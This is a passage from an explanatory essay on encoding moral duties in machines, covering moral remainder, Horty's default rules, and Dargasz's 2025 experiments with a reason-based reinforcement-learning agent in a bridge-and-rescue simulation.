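The format must allow for claims that nobody can waive. Wright gives the Kantian argument against slave contracts, that people who gave up all their freedom would make themselves things, and a thing cannot be bound by a contract. Other duties, such as Ross's duty of self-improvement, have no obvious claimant, so the claimant's name must sometimes be left blank.

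With these additions, a program can represent the direction of a duty quite well, but it still can't determine whether a particular waiver is valid. Carla might have agreed while half asleep, or because Hal told her she had plenty of insulin left when she didn't. Somebody has to decide whether her words counted as permission, just as somebody had to decide whether taking the insulin counted as theft.

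### What remains after a justified breach

Suppose we accept that Hal may take the insulin without permission to save his life. "Permitted" is then the right verdict both in this case and in the case where Carla agreed. But Hal has different duties afterwards:

| What happened | Verdict on taking the insulin | What Hal owes Carla afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Carla gave it to him as a present | Permitted | Thanks |
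| He took it without asking, to save his life | Permitted | An explanation and replacement insulin |
| He took it without asking, for no good reason | Forbidden | An apology and replacement insulin |

Philosophers use the term *moral remainder* for what is left over after a justified breach of an obligation. Ross thought that someone who breaks an appointment with a friend to help accident victims should feel compunction, though not shame, and should make it up to the friend somehow. This fits his view that an overridden duty still holds.

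A designer can therefore choose between two encodings that give the same verdict but lead to different behaviour later. The first is a single rule with an exception, such as "do not take property unless a life depends on it". Hal has not broken this rule, so the program has no breach to act on. The second has two duties, and the duty to save life overrides the duty to respect property. The program can then record that Hal's duty to Carla was overridden and activate a further duty to replace what he took.

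Some defeated duties leave no remainder. Wright describes a country where one law requires drivers to stop at stop signs and another forbids them to stop in front of military bases. A local agency then puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Kant denied that duties could genuinely conflict, and Wright interprets this as a demand that the legal system revise its laws to make them consistent. If a court decides that drivers should obey the sign, a driver who stops there owes the army nothing. Carla, by contrast, has a complaint because she has lost something that belonged to her.

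The encoded duty therefore needs a further entry that records what is owed if another duty overrides it. With that entry, a program can apologize or order more insulin. It cannot produce the compunction Ross describes, but that matters only if we want the machine to feel that it has wronged someone, rather than just repair the damage.

### Reasons as default rules

Ross's account requires a format in which a duty can be overridden and still count as a duty. The philosopher John Horty developed one by treating reasons as *default rules*. A default rule has the form X → Y, where X is a fact that counts as a reason and Y is the conduct it supports. Unlike an ordinary logical conditional, a default rule can be overridden by a stronger one. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) uses Horty's account to design a machine that combines moral reasons with reinforcement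 learning.

Their example is a robot that must cross a narrow bridge to deliver a parcel. It has two default rules:

- If a person is on the bridge, wait.
- If a person is drowning, rescue them.

The rescue rule has the higher priority. The difficult case is when a person on the bridge blocks the robot's path to someone in the water, so the robot cannot both wait and carry out the rescue.

To find out what the robot ought to do, the program considers each set of rules that the robot could accept. Given such a set, a rule is *binding* if it passes three tests:

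1. It is triggered, meaning that its reason follows from the facts and the conclusions of the accepted rules.
2. It is not in conflict with the accepted rules, meaning that the facts and those rules' conclusions do not exclude what it supports.
3. It is not defeated by a triggered rule of higher priority that supports something incompatible.

A set of rules is suitable for guiding the robot if it contains exactly the rules that are binding given that set. The set containing only the rescue rule is suitable, but the set containing only the waiting rule is not, because the rescue rule defeats the waiting rule. The robot should therefore attempt the rescue. If the person on the bridge weren't in the way, both rules would be binding. If neither rule had priority, each would form a suitable set on its own, and the robot would choose between them at random.

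This format restores some of what a flag leaves out. Each rule contains its reason, so a program can distinguish paying fifty pounds because of a promise from paying it because of a broken window. The rule about waiting is also still triggered when the rescue rule defeats it, so a designer could add a procedure that later looks up defeated rules and works out what the robot owes the people affected. Horty has a version in which the priorities depend on further reasons. If the person in the water is a strong swimmer, for example, that could be a reason to wait after all.

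### What the reason-based agent did

Lisa Dargasz built and tested an agent of this type for a 2025 master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The agent starts without moral rules and learns them from a *moral judge*. When the agent neglects an obligation, the judge names the obligation and the reason for it. The agent then adds the corresponding rule and gives it priority over the rules it was following. A person could act as the judge, but the tests used a program that already contained the rules and their order.

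Separate neural networks turned the agent's obligations into movements. One was trained to rescue people, one to predict which moves would push somebody off the bridge, and one to deliver the parcel. The main test used a small grid where one person crossed the bridge and another could fall into the water at a fixed spot.

The agent delivered its parcel in all 1,000 runs and rescued someone in all 631 runs where anyone ended up in the water. It pushed a person off the bridge 44 times, the same as the number of runs in which it detected a conflict between its duties. It had learned the judge's priorities and acted on them.

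Dargasz compared it with an agent trained on a single reward for deliveries, rescues and not pushing people, and calculated the ethical weight with Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method. This agent also delivered every parcel. It carried out rescues in all 874 runs where they were needed and never pushed anyone. It had learned that it had time to let the person on the bridge move on before saving the person in the water. It had also learned where people fell in, and it waited there in advance.

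The agent without explicit reasons did better in this test if we judge only by conduct. Dargasz argues that this agent had learned accidental features of one simulation, and that the judge was not supposed to know how long people took to drown. The reason-based agent followed its rule without relying on that information. This is a fair defence of the reason-based agent's priorities, but the remaining tests only partly support the reasons.

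In some of these tests, chance determined whether people drowned and whether a collision pushed somebody into the water. Each run began with a conflict between the duties, and a collision had a 0.5 chance of pushing the person off the bridge:

| Chance of drowning at each step | Successful rescues in 1,000 runs | People pushed off the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 761 | 456 |
| 0.3 | 413 | 450 |

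The agent hurried to the rescue every time, even though at the higher risk of drowning it pushed somebody into the water more often than it completed a rescue. Its rules contained no probabilities, so the risk did not affect its decision. Dargasz acknowledges that a moral judge might reasonably want such chances to count. These tests have no comparison with the reward-trained agent because the method used for that agent does not work in environments with chance.

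In another experiment, the dangerous spot moved from the shore to a bridge. The reason-based agent then made only 99 rescues in 396 runs where somebody fell in, and a reward-trained agent made 61 in 791. The reason-based agent still recognised its duty to rescue the person, but its rescue network kept heading for the old spot. Because the agent's reasons were separate from its skills, retraining that network was enough to fix the fault, whereas the reward-trained agent needed a new ethical weight and complete retraining.

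The agent could also break a duty without detecting the violation. In one test, a person always stood on the left of two bridges during training and on the right one afterwards. The agent pushed the person off in 438 of 1,000 runs and never detected a conflict. It had no competing duty, but the network that predicted collisions had not learned that the right bridge was now dangerous.

After pushing someone into the water, the agent usually rescued that person first. Dargasz explains that the rescue network went to the nearest person because its reward depended on getting everybody out quickly. The rescue order is therefore not evidence of a moral remainder, even though it resembles an attempt to make amends. The agent stored "a person is in the water" whether the person had slipped or the agent had pushed them. It would have needed a record of its own part in the accident to treat the two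 cases differently.

### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines cannot act for the right reasons, even if their decisions were indistinguishable from a good person's, or better. They were writing about autonomous weapons, but the argument applies to any machine that acts on encoded duties.

Purves and colleagues give the example of a racist soldier who fights in a just war. He kills only enemy soldiers whom the laws of war allow him to kill, but he does it because he hates their ethnic group. Most people would think something is morally wrong with his conduct even if he never breaks a rule. Purves and colleagues conclude that it matters whether someone acts for the right reasons.

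On this view, acting for a reason requires a psychological attitude, such as a belief and a desire, or taking some fact to count in favour of the act. Machines have no such attitudes, so their decisions are morally deficient in at least one respect, however good the results.

Dargasz's agent is a partial answer. Baum and colleagues call an act *internally* justified if the reasons the agent has support it, and *externally* justified if the reasons that actually exist support it. Dargasz's agent abandons its parcel when somebody is drowning because that fact triggers a rule. A machine trained on a single reward might do the same without representing the fact as a reason. But Purves and colleagues could reply that storing a fact in a rule is not the same as caring about it, and Dargasz accepts that artificial agents lack motives in the human sense.

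Bench-Capon argues instead that a machine need only behave acceptably, and he compares ethical machines with conventional ones such as cars, which have to meet safety standards. He thinks society needs ethical machines now and can already build what he calls "thin" ones, which follow rules and leave the moral motive to the designer. He thinks machines with an ethics of their own may be a long way off.

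Wright also argues for caring mainly about conduct. Nobody can force another person to act for ethical reasons, because someone who obeys under threat is acting to avoid punishment. The law therefore requires only outward conduct from people, and it would be odd to demand more from a machine. Wright adds that if future machines could choose their own principles, forcing ethical rules on them would violate their freedom.

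For a checker that only gives advice, the reply is convincing. If Hal asks whether he may take the insulin, Hal is the one who acts, and he can act for good or bad reasons whatever the program stores. The argument is stronger against a robot that takes the insulin for him. Even then, Purves and colleagues show at most that the robot's conduct has one defect, which other benefits could outweigh. If a robot saved more lives than a human carer, few patients would refuse it for lacking a good motive.

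The comparison with the racist soldier does raise a more practical worry. For now, his hatred happens to lead him to act within the laws of war. If he met a wounded prisoner in a situation his orders didn't cover, a commander would have good reason to worry. The same applies to a machine that has behaved acceptably in every test, because it may next face a case unlike any of those tested.

### Extending a rule to an unforeseen case

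Suppose Carla's care robot has the rule "do not let visitors in after ten at night". Her family might have chosen it to keep burglars out or to let her sleep. So far, the only late visitors have been noisy strangers, and both reasons supported turning them away. The stored rule and all the past verdicts are the same whichever reason the family had. The reasons separate only when something new happens:

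| New case | If the reason is burglary | If the reason is sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Carla's sister, whom the robot recognises, arrives at eleven | Let her in | Ask her to come back tomorrow |
| A stranger wants to come in at noon | Keep the door locked | Sleep is no reason to refuse |
| A friend telephones at eleven | Put the call through | Take a message |

The original rule doesn't cover a visitor at noon or a telephone call, and it may give the wrong answer about Carla's sister. The family could add exceptions, but Bench-Capon thinks that nobody can foresee them all. A robot that stored the reason for the rule could use it in cases like these. With the default rule "if an unknown person wants to come in, keep the door locked", it could handle both the sister and the stranger at noon.

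The stored reason has to be general enough to cover similar dangers. In Dargasz's tests, the reason against pushing people was that a person was on the bridge. This reason would not apply if the robot met somebody at the edge of a pier, although the danger would be the same. A better reason would be that the person could fall into the water.

Horty's format can make this connection through background knowledge, since a default rule is triggered when its reason follows from the known facts. Dargasz gives the example that a drowning person is a person in need. From this fact and the rule "if a person is in need, help them", the robot can infer a duty to help someone who is drowning. Adding the fact that a diabetic without insulin is also in need makes the same rule cover Hal. Somebody still has to supply these facts, and a mistake in them can extend a duty too far. If they include the claim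 that anybody who wants something is in need, the robot will try to help a burglar find Carla's jewellery.

Even a well-chosen reason can leave open how an agent should act. In Dargasz's tests, the judge taught the agent not to push people. Under the judge's interpretation, the agent had to stay off the bridge while anyone was crossing. The agent's network had learned only to avoid collisions, so it would walk onto an occupied bridge and stop just short of the other person. Both interpretations keep people out of the water. But someone who is afraid of falling may not want a robot that close behind them, and "do not push" doesn't specify whether that fear should count.
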